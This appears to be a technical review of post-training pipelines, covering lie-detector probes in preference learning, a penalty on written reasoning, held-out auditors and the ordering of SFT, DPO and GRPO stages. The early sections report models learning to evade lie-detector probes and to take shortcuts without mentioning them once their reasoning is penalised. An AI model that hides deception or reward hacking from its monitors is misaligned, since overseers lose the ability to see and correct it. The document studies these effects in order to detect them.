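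### Larger models and unfamiliar data

The closest thing to a replication is *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes both original authors. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep every policy at about the same distance from its reference policy.

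When the probe's true positive rate was 99%, the share of answers that were deceptive and unflagged fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was clear at true positive rates of 80% or more and doubtful below that, and the largest model had only one run. The decline is good news for the method, since a larger model might have been better at finding the probe's weaknesses. But 14% is still high for a probe that catches nearly every lie in the dataset.

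The reference model mattered about as much as the reward model. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of a reference that already lied and the effect of a reward model that preferred undetected lies. Larger reference models lied less, which helps explain why results improved with size. The reference is trained on the chosen answers, and at a true positive rate of 70%, about 30% of the answers the labelling formula chooses are lies. Since a KL penalty preserves the reference's faults, developers should train the reference on answers that experts have confirmed, if they can afford to.

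A cheaper version of the method drops the expert labellers and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not it is true. At true positive rates of 90% or more, this left 10% to 20% undetected deception, about the same as the full method. It did no worse when the probe wrongly flagged up to half of truthful answers. A rough calculation shows why. If the probe flags 99% of lies and 50% of truths, and its errors are independent, the truthful answer still wins about 69% of pairs, because the lie nearly always gets the same penalty. But DolusChat doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the false flags made the policy less helpful.

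False flags became a serious problem when the probe's training data did not match the answers it had to check. On familiar data, a probe that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged under 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. Probes for Qwen models trained on MASK, the honesty test mentioned earlier, wrongly flagged over 30% when catching the same share of lies. Probes trained on other models' answers also did badly on the policy's own. When set to catch a high share of an 8-billion-parameter model's lies, they flagged more than half of its truthful answers. Developers who train on the policy's own answers should train the probe on them too.

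Neither study put the probe's score directly into the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) did, and that they also saw evasion but could prevent it with a strong enough KL penalty or a suitable weight on the probe's score. Ordinary tests of a detector don't show how well it will work when a policy is trained against it. *Did you lie?* (2026), a large evaluation of lie detectors, lists not having tested this among its limitations. It also found that detectors can do substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie, so a probe tested only on instructed lies may have a lower true positive rate in practice than its developers think.

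### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before giving a final answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have an auditor read it, partly because shortcuts often appear in it before the model takes them. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a unit test pass without fixing the code.

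*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details are in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run did not contribute to any production model. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

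If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty suppressed such talk in the penalised run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can produce without it. The result fits earlier work. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) found that penalising suspicious reasoning can help at first, but that too much training teaches agents to hide their intent while they go on cheating.

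### Should developers train on audit signals at all?

Some researchers and commentators think developers should never train on the tools they use to detect misbehaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that training on such a tool teaches the model to defeat it, and that developers then can no longer tell what the model is doing when they most need to know.

MacDermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose 10% of a lab's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that really has the intended goals, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the lab runs the test only after training and discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

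If the lab penalises failing the test during training, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, MacDermott expects the misaligned models to become undetectable, leaving the chance at about 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about how training would go and assumes the test is easy to fool. In the lie-detector experiments, some policies did become honest.

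Using the test only at the end also has problems. In this example, 18% of models pass, so the lab would need an average of between five and six complete training runs to get one that passes. The lab may be able to afford that for a small model but not for a frontier one. One reader pointed out that the lab's ideas may succeed or fail together, which would make trying another less useful. If the lab starts with a 1% chance of success and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the chance to 2%. More tests can help if they make different mistakes. A second, independent test as good as the first would raise the 50% chance to 90%.

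One argument for training on audit signals is that leaving a detector out of training doesn't remove the pressure to deceive if the rest of the reward creates it. Without the probe in Cundy and Gleave's setup, the cheaper labellers would have made every choice and preferred the lie 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave also calculate that using the probe to decide which answers the experts review requires fewer expert labels than choosing answers at random, as long as the policy doesn't adapt to the probe.

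*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signals of good behaviour, though it concedes that this also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. A reply to MacDermott, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, observes that ordinary training objectives already contain many such signals. If so, developers have to decide which to train on and which to hold back.

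That decision should depend on how hard the signal would be to replace. If an auditor checks answers for refund promises, developers can train on its flags and still find out whether the promises have stopped, because people can read the answers. A probe or a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning provides information that may not appear in the answer, so developers may have no other way to check once the policy has learned to evade it.

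For written reasoning, the evidence favours keeping auditors out of the reward. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. The evidence on probes is more mixed. Training on an accurate probe with a strong KL penalty can make a policy more honest, but a team that trains on its only probe would have trouble telling whether the policy had become more honest.

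### Comparing a training auditor with a held-out one

A practical compromise is to label the training data offline with one auditor and keep a different kind of auditor out of training. Offline labelling lets people inspect the labels before they affect the policy. The lie-detector results suggest this approach is safest with DPO. With GRPO, the auditor should catch more than 90% of violations on relevant data, and the KL penalty should hold the policy close to a reference that developers trust. Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring in addition to these measures.

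The held-out auditor should differ in what it reads as well as in how it was trained. If a probe labels the data, the held-out auditor could be a judge that checks answers against order records, or a team of human reviewers.

Suppose the training auditor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, as in the earlier example with 8,000 outputs. The held-out auditor catches 80% and wrongly flags 4%. Before training, 5% of answers are violations. Training might then reduce violations to 1%, or it might leave them at 5% and teach the policy to write ones that the training auditor catches only a tenth of the time:

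| | Flagged by the training auditor | Flagged by the held-out auditor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| After real improvement | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| After evasion | 2.4% | 7.8% |

The training auditor's flag rate looks slightly better after evasion than after real improvement. The held-out auditor tells the two cases apart. Developers shouldn't expect both rates to fall by the same proportion, because false alarms make up more of the held-out auditor's flags. They can correct for this by estimating the violation rate from each auditor:

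$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

After real improvement, both auditors give an estimate of 1%. After evasion, the training auditor gives about 0.5% and the held-out auditor gives 5%. A gap that large strongly suggests that the training auditor's error rates have changed. With 1,000 answers per check, the held-out auditor's fall from 7.8% to 4.8% would be nearly three times its standard error, but with 300 answers the fall could easily be chance.

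Reading only the answers on which the auditors disagree takes less work. If the auditors' errors are independent, about half of the answers flagged only by the held-out auditor would be violations if the policy had learned evasion, compared with about 2% if it had really improved. In a sample of 50 of these answers, a reader would expect to find about 25 violations in the first case and one in the second.

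All of this depends on the held-out auditor catching violations that the training auditor misses. Suppose it catches 80% of violations overall but only 20% of the ones the training auditor misses. It would then flag 5.1% of answers after evasion and 4.8% after real improvement, too small a difference for developers to tell the two apart. Before training, developers should collect violations that the training auditor missed and measure the held-out auditor's true positive rate on them. They can also run a small experiment, deliberately training against one auditor and measuring how much worse the others become at finding the remaining violations.

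### Keeping the held-out auditor out of training

A held-out auditor can affect training even when it isn't part of the reward. If developers use it to filter preference pairs, choose prompts or compare dozens of versions of the policy, they are selecting for answers that it passes. MacDermott accepts that this kind of overfitting can happen but considers it much less of a problem than training on the test directly. If developers add the held-out auditor's flags to the training data, they need a new held-out auditor for the next round.

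Signals can also get into the reward by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed written reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes for one of those two models, mostly near the end of training.

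Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. The sample will almost certainly include an affected episode if 8% of episodes are affected, but the chance is only 1% if 0.01% are. An automatic test can cover far more episodes. It changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the episode alone and checks whether the reward changes by more than its normal random variation. Developers can test for leaks from a held-out auditor in the same way, by changing its recorded verdict and recalculating the reward.

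After a leak, an overall score may not show the damage. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research considers a similar accident at OpenAI and imagines a grader that penalises reasoning only in the rare cases where it reveals a misaligned goal. The policy could learn to leave out only those goals, so the average monitorability of its reasoning would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely. Still, developers should compare their two auditors separately for each serious kind of violation, using prompts designed to provoke it, because ordinary prompts may produce too few cases to reveal a change.

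## Choosing the order of the training stages

Part of the order follows from what each stage needs. Developers have to measure an auditor's errors before they can trust its labels, and they need those labels before they can build preference pairs or train a reward model. They have to train the reward model before reinforcement learning can use its scores. The held-out auditor should also be ready at the start, so that developers can measure its flag rate on the SFT model and compare later rates with it.

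Reinforcement learning also needs a policy that already writes answers a grader can score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave multiple-choice survey questions to three base models. Each model picked the first option, whatever it was, on about 95% or more of the questions. Rewarding particular answers would have taught these models very little, because their samples would hardly have differed. SFT on the answer format fixed this.

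The policy must also succeed some of the time. If 1% of its answers to a prompt are correct, a GRPO group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If 10% are correct, the chance is 81%. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes setting the starting difficulty of 400 types of generated problem so that the policy solved about half the problems of each type. During training, a program made a problem type harder when more than 70% of the answers in a group were correct and easier when none were.

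Developers should also divide up their prompts before the first stage. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on NVIDIA models, describes keeping the SFT and reinforcement learning prompts completely separate so that the policy could not earn reward by repeating memorised answers. An audited pipeline also needs a separate set for the held-out auditor.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for starting with off-policy stages. Answers from outside the policy can introduce behaviour it would seldom produce by itself, whereas training on its own samples corrects what it already does. This puts SFT first, but doesn't settle whether DPO comes before or after reinforcement learning, or whether preference training comes before or after reasoning training.

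### DPO before or after reinforcement learning

The open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and Verma uses the same order for a web agent. Verma says the model learns form from SFT, taste from preference tuning, and judgement from reinforcement learning in which a program judges its outputs.

DPO takes little enough compute to repeat several times before a more compute-intensive reinforcement learning run. It can also make violations less common before the policy is trained on a task reward that encourages them. Suppose the online shop rewards its policy for closing customer complaints, and the auditor misses some refund promises. If the policy makes a refund promise in 20% of its answers, a group of eight answers will contain at least one such promise 83% of the time. If DPO first cuts the rate from 20% to 2%, only 15% of groups will contain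 one, so GRPO has far fewer chances to reinforce a missed promise. The audit penalty will also apply less often, but that matters less if the violation is already rare.

The main drawback is that DPO's faults can survive the next stage. In OLMo 3, the sycophancy that appeared after DPO remained after reinforcement learning. A KL penalty can make this worse because it keeps the model close to a reference model, which at this stage is normally the DPO model with those faults.

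Meta chose the opposite order for Llama 4 in 2025: light SFT, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta explained that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, which limits exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. The final DPO stage dealt with remaining problems with answer quality.

A late DPO stage may suit a team whose auditor is too weak for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, DPO produced much less deception than GRPO when the lie detector missed many lies, but DPO ran straight after SFT, so this is only indirect evidence for putting it last. The team would also need to collect new preference pairs from the policy after reinforcement learning and recheck the auditor on them.

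These accounts describe pipelines that worked. They can't settle which order is better, because the teams also used different models, data and rewards.

### An experiment that swapped DPO and GRPO

Liu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison using survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups of Americans fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), people with more and less education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). They reworded half the questions in 25 ways each and trained only on the reworded versions.

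For each pair of groups, 11 datasets varied the share of the training signal that came from one group's answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In SFT, that share of the examples used the group's answer as the target. In DPO, every pair contained an answer from each group, and the share determined how often each group's answer was the chosen one. In GRPO, a program picked one group's answer at random for each prompt, in the same proportions, and rewarded the samples that matched it.

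One study trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. Every stage before the last used evenly balanced data, so the results show how strongly the last stage's data shaped the model.

The main measure was amplification. If 70% of the final dataset favours Democratic answers, and the trained model sides with Democrats on 85% of the questions where it agrees with either party, the amplification is 15 points. The reported scores average this over the eight unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%. A model that matched every mixture exactly would score 0, one that always gave the more common answer would score 25, and one that always stayed neutral would score −25.

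Averaged over the three pairs of groups, the scores on the questions covered by training were:

| Training path | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

When both methods were used, finishing with GRPO gave less amplification than finishing with DPO in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair. The exception was Qwen3 on the education questions, where the path ending in DPO scored −5.7. Qwen3 was also the only model whose lowest average came without any DPO.

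Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves GRPO with less to learn from. DPO makes a model more confident in one answer, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the answers are the same. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them 60% of the time, all eight will match in about 2% of groups. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, they will match in 92%. The confidence measurements fit this account. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence after training on balanced data was below 0.25 for SFT alone, about 0.5 for SFT then GRPO, and over 0.9 for SFT, DPO, then GRPO.

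The ranking depends on how the models answer. When they wrote out their reasoning first, amplification largely disappeared, and the scores for the two paths ending in DPO became negative. Many current models reason before answering, so the table's results may not apply to them. The ranking can also change if the score uses the probabilities of all the options instead of only the most likely one. On the half of the questions left out of training, the models moved in the direction of the data, but nearly always by less than the mixture itself.

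### How much of the earlier training survives

The path with the least amplification was often hard to correct. Liu and colleagues made 11 starting versions of each model by running SFT on the party questions with different mixtures. The Llama versions ranged from siding with Democrats on none of the questions to siding with them on 99%. Every later stage except the last used the same mixture as SFT. The researchers then tried all 11 mixtures in the final stage to see whether any would make the model side equally with both parties.

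| Training path | Llama 3.1: not rebalanced | Qwen3: not rebalanced | OLMo 2: not rebalanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT, SFT again | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| SFT, then DPO or GRPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

Across the three models, finishing with GRPO left 17 of 33 starting versions unbalanced, and finishing with DPO left 10. The difference comes almost entirely from OLMo 2, and in Qwen3 finishing with DPO left more versions unbalanced. It is therefore safer to conclude that using both methods makes an early preference harder to remove than to conclude that one particular order always does.

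Even that conclusion is tentative, because the longer paths included two stages of training on the unbalanced data before the final stage, compared with one for the shorter paths. The extra training may account for part of the difference. The second round of SFT may also have worked so well because its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. These runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why preferences survived GRPO.

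DPO was slow to undo an existing preference. A balanced final dataset changed the Llama models' preferences only slightly, and the most extreme models returned to neutral only when a clear majority of the answers opposed their preference.

Models with similar final scores also differed in how easily further training could change them. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that sided with Democrats after three training stages and fine-tuned some of them on Republican answers. This reversed 28% of the Democratic answers in models that had favoured Democrats since SFT, compared with 83% in models that had favoured Republicans after SFT and switched in later stages. With two stages the gap was much smaller, at 26% and 37%. A violation that developers teach during SFT and train away later might likewise return when a customer fine-tunes the model, so it is worth removing from the SFT data.

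The study used no auditor and looked at political opinions rather than violations. Its minority labels were also spread at random, whereas an auditor tends to miss the same kind of violation every time. Still, the results suggest what to check in each order. If DPO comes first, developers should test the policy for unwanted habits and measure how varied its answers are before starting GRPO, which may not be able to remove the habits or restore lost variety. If DPO comes last, they should mainly check the balance of the DPO dataset. For instance, if refusals win 70% of the pairs on borderline prompts, the final policy may refuse more than 70% of such prompts.

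### Preferences first, then reasoning

Many developers now run reinforcement learning more than once, with a reward model for general quality and programs that check mathematics or code. The Nemotron-Cascade models started with the preference stage. Wang and colleagues trained them with GRPO in this order: general preferences, precise instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. They tested the models after every stage. These are the scores, in per cent, of the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning:

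| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

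ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user requests. IFEval checks whether answers obey exact instructions, such as a word limit. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software.

Preference training raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, although its prompts contained no competitive programming. The later programming stage added less than half as much. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from preference training to shorter reasoning with less repetition, which helps the model finish within its 64,000-token limit. The training setup encouraged brevity because answers were limited to 12,000 tokens and the reward model tended to give low scores to reasoning that the limit had cut off. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning to be concise, which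 developers could also reward directly.

The researchers left mathematics out of the preference stage because the reward model scored it less reliably than a program would. In an early experiment, including it lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

The same stage reduced IFEval by 20.7 points in this model and by 14 to 21 points in the two others that Wang and colleagues trained. The reward model gave higher scores for qualities that could conflict with exact instructions. The next stage more than made up the loss, but a badly written summary of the right length would have earned full marks under a reward based only on instructions. For the models that always reason first, they therefore used a gate. An answer that broke an instruction scored 0. Any other answer scored 1, plus a value between 0 and 1 for how well the reward model rated it within its group.

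This table shows the effect of each stage only in the order the researchers used. They had earlier tried mathematics and programming first, with preferences and instructions afterwards. They report that starting the mathematics stage from a preference-trained model gave better results and needed fewer steps, and that putting instructions before preferences gave "much worse results", but they publish no figures for either comparison. Running the mathematics stage directly after preferences rather than after instructions made little difference.

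### Why NVIDIA changed the order

Three months later, NVIDIA used a different order for the next version, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Training started with instructions, followed by a mixed stage of science questions, tool use and structured output. The policy then learned from a teacher model (distillation) before moving on to preferences, long documents, programming and software repair. Yang, Liu and colleagues write that the best order "is not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves.

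One rule is to choose the order in which the stages least harm one another's results. In one case, training on exact instructions lowered the model's ArenaHard performance, whereas a new preference stage barely affected instruction following. It therefore made sense to train on instructions first and use the preference stage to recover the lost ArenaHard performance.

The preference stage changed a great deal between the two versions. In the first, it ran for about 800 steps with no KL penalty, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model. In the second, it ran for about 30 steps with a KL penalty, and a much larger model compared the answers after reasoning about them. The second version also trained only on answers with written reasoning, because including answers without it had harmed instruction following. Yang and colleagues do not test these changes separately, but any of them could explain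 why the stage stopped damaging instruction following. Two published stage orders can therefore both list "preferences" but involve very different amounts of training.

They combined stages when the tasks did not interfere. Science questions, tool use and structured output improved together, and the answers took similar amounts of time to generate and check. Mixing other tasks into the long-document stage lowered unrelated scores, so they kept that stage separate.

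### Reasoning first, then preferences

Zyphra's model ZAYA1-8B has 8 billion parameters but uses only about 0.7 billion for each token. Its reinforcement learning began with 1,480 steps on puzzles, mathematics and code, followed by 384 steps on chat and instructions. Washbourne and colleagues wanted to improve the model's abilities as much as possible with rewards that a program could check, before introducing a reward model.

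The last stage was meant to change the model only slightly. It used the lowest learning rates of the run, and its instruction tasks had a gate like the one in Nemotron-Cascade.

Washbourne and colleagues present this as a recipe and don't test the order of its stages. They compare the SFT model with the final one but not the stages in between. Their best-known mathematics results, including 91.9% on AIME 2025 with extra computation when answering, come from the version before the chat and instruction stage, so they can't show whether that stage harmed the model's reasoning.

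The two approaches may conflict less than they seem to. Nemotron-Cascade gained much of its concision from the preference stage. ZAYA1-8B used a separate length reward during its reasoning stages, which gave a bonus to shorter correct answers, with a larger bonus for easier problems. A team that already controls length through a reward may gain less from putting preferences first.

There is little evidence on how either order affects safety. The main results for ZAYA1-8B and both Nemotron-Cascade models cover reasoning, coding, instruction following and general quality, but include no test of harmful answers or needless refusals. The ArenaHard score stayed within about 3 points of its peak through the four later Nemotron-Cascade stages, which suggests that reasoning training preserves general answer quality. Developers would have to test with an auditor whether models would also keep following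 a rule against unsafe medical advice.

### Alternating stages

Some projects return to SFT after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in 2025, with SFT on a small set of examples, then with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It filtered answers from the resulting model and used them, along with more general data, for another round of SFT. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

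The filtering step is a convenient place to use an auditor. In the earlier example with 8,000 outputs, dropping every flagged output would cut the share of violations from 5% to about 0.5%. However, the remaining violations would be the kinds the auditor misses, and SFT would teach the policy to imitate them.

SFT can also erase behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the policy keeps sampling its own earlier behaviour, which survives as long as it still earns reward. SFT does not reinforce old behaviour unless the new dataset contains examples of it. In the survey-question experiment, a second round of SFT removed every starting preference. That round followed SFT, not reinforcement learning, so the effect after reinforcement learning may differ somewhat. Developers who return to SFT should still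 include examples of every standard they want the policy to keep.

Distillation offers a gentler way to repair lost abilities. In the method that Yang and colleagues use, the current policy writes an answer, and a teacher then scores each token by

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{policy}}(y_t)$$

where both probabilities take the prompt and the preceding tokens into account. If the teacher gives a token a 40% chance and the policy gives it 20%, the score is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the two agree, the score is zero. Every token gets its own score, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage.

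The teachers were earlier versions of the same model, each the best in one area. The original SFT model was the teacher for mathematics, and a separate copy trained only on preferences was the teacher for general quality. On the harder ArenaHard prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while preference training from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160 steps. These step counts exclude the training of the preference teacher.

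A teacher model can pass on traits other than the skill it is meant to teach. Liu and colleagues used models with strong opinions to answer 5,000 ordinary questions from each of three test sets, one of them school mathematics. Smaller models trained on those answers moved towards their teacher's opinions in every combination tested, although the questions did not ask for opinions. Developers should therefore run their full set of audits on each teacher before using it, even if it is an older version of their own model.

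Another kind of alternation repeats the whole cycle of labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning, as Safe RLHF does over three rounds. This order suits projects where new violations keep appearing, but every round needs fresh labels.

### Testing an order before committing to it

Published orders differ, so a team with enough computing power can try both on a small model. The runs should start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts, reward and number of training steps. The DPO pairs are harder to match. Pairs sampled from the SFT model would put late DPO at a disadvantage, because the policy has changed by then. It is fairer to sample and audit the same number of new pairs just before each DPO stage, as the team would do in practice.

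Suppose one order leaves a violation rate of 2% and the other leaves 4%. With 1,000 hand-labelled answers from each model, the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error. This standard error reflects only the chance involved in which answers were labelled. Two runs of the same order can also give different results, so the team should repeat each order with other random seeds. Liu and colleagues used two extra seeds for this purpose. The result may not hold for a larger model, since the effect of order varied so much even among three models of similar size.

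Whatever the order, developers should save a copy of the policy after each stage and run the same tests on every copy. The tests should include more than an overall score, because a team that watched only ArenaHard would have missed the drop in IFEval after Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage.

Simple checks during a stage can also stop a fault from reaching the next one. Washbourne and colleagues compressed successive chunks of each answer with ordinary file-compression software. A chunk that shrank to less than 5% of its original size was almost certainly repeating earlier text, so the answer received no reward, even if its final result was correct.

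The table below gives an order of training stages for each common situation and labels the evidence for it. "Controlled" means researchers changed the order or the method while keeping the data comparable. "Before and after" means they measured the effect of a stage without trying it elsewhere in the order. "Recipe" means a team used the order without publishing either kind of test.

| Situation | Order it favours | Main risk | Audit between stages | Evidence |
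|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's answers are rarely gradable | SFT before any reinforcement learning | SFT teaches violations that return later | Share of gradable answers; flags on the SFT data | Controlled for the lasting effect of SFT |
| Preference pairs are well checked, and safe habits must come before a task reward | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Faults from DPO persist, and answers become too uniform | Sycophancy, over-refusal and variety of answers after DPO | Recipe for the order; controlled for persistence, with results that vary by model |
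| Reinforcement learning needs wide exploration, and only small faults of manner remain | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO | DPO exaggerates an imbalance in its data | Balance of the new pairs; held-out auditor and reasoning tests after DPO | Recipe for the order; controlled for amplification, mainly in answers without reasoning |
| The SFT model is long-winded or repetitive | Preferences, then reasoning | Exact instructions suffer | Instruction tests, answer length and held-out auditor after each stage | Before and after |
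| Reasoning matters most, and another reward already controls length | Reasoning, then a short preference stage | The last stage weakens reasoning | Reasoning tests and held-out auditor before and after the last stage | Recipe |
| One stage damages another's results, but the reverse does little harm | The damaging stage first | The later stage repairs only part of the damage | Both scores after both stages | Before and after |
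| A later stage has damaged an earlier ability | Distillation from the best earlier copy, or another round of SFT | The policy copies the teacher's faults or forgets a standard | Full audit of the teacher and the new data, then of the policy | Before and after for distillation; recipe for more SFT |
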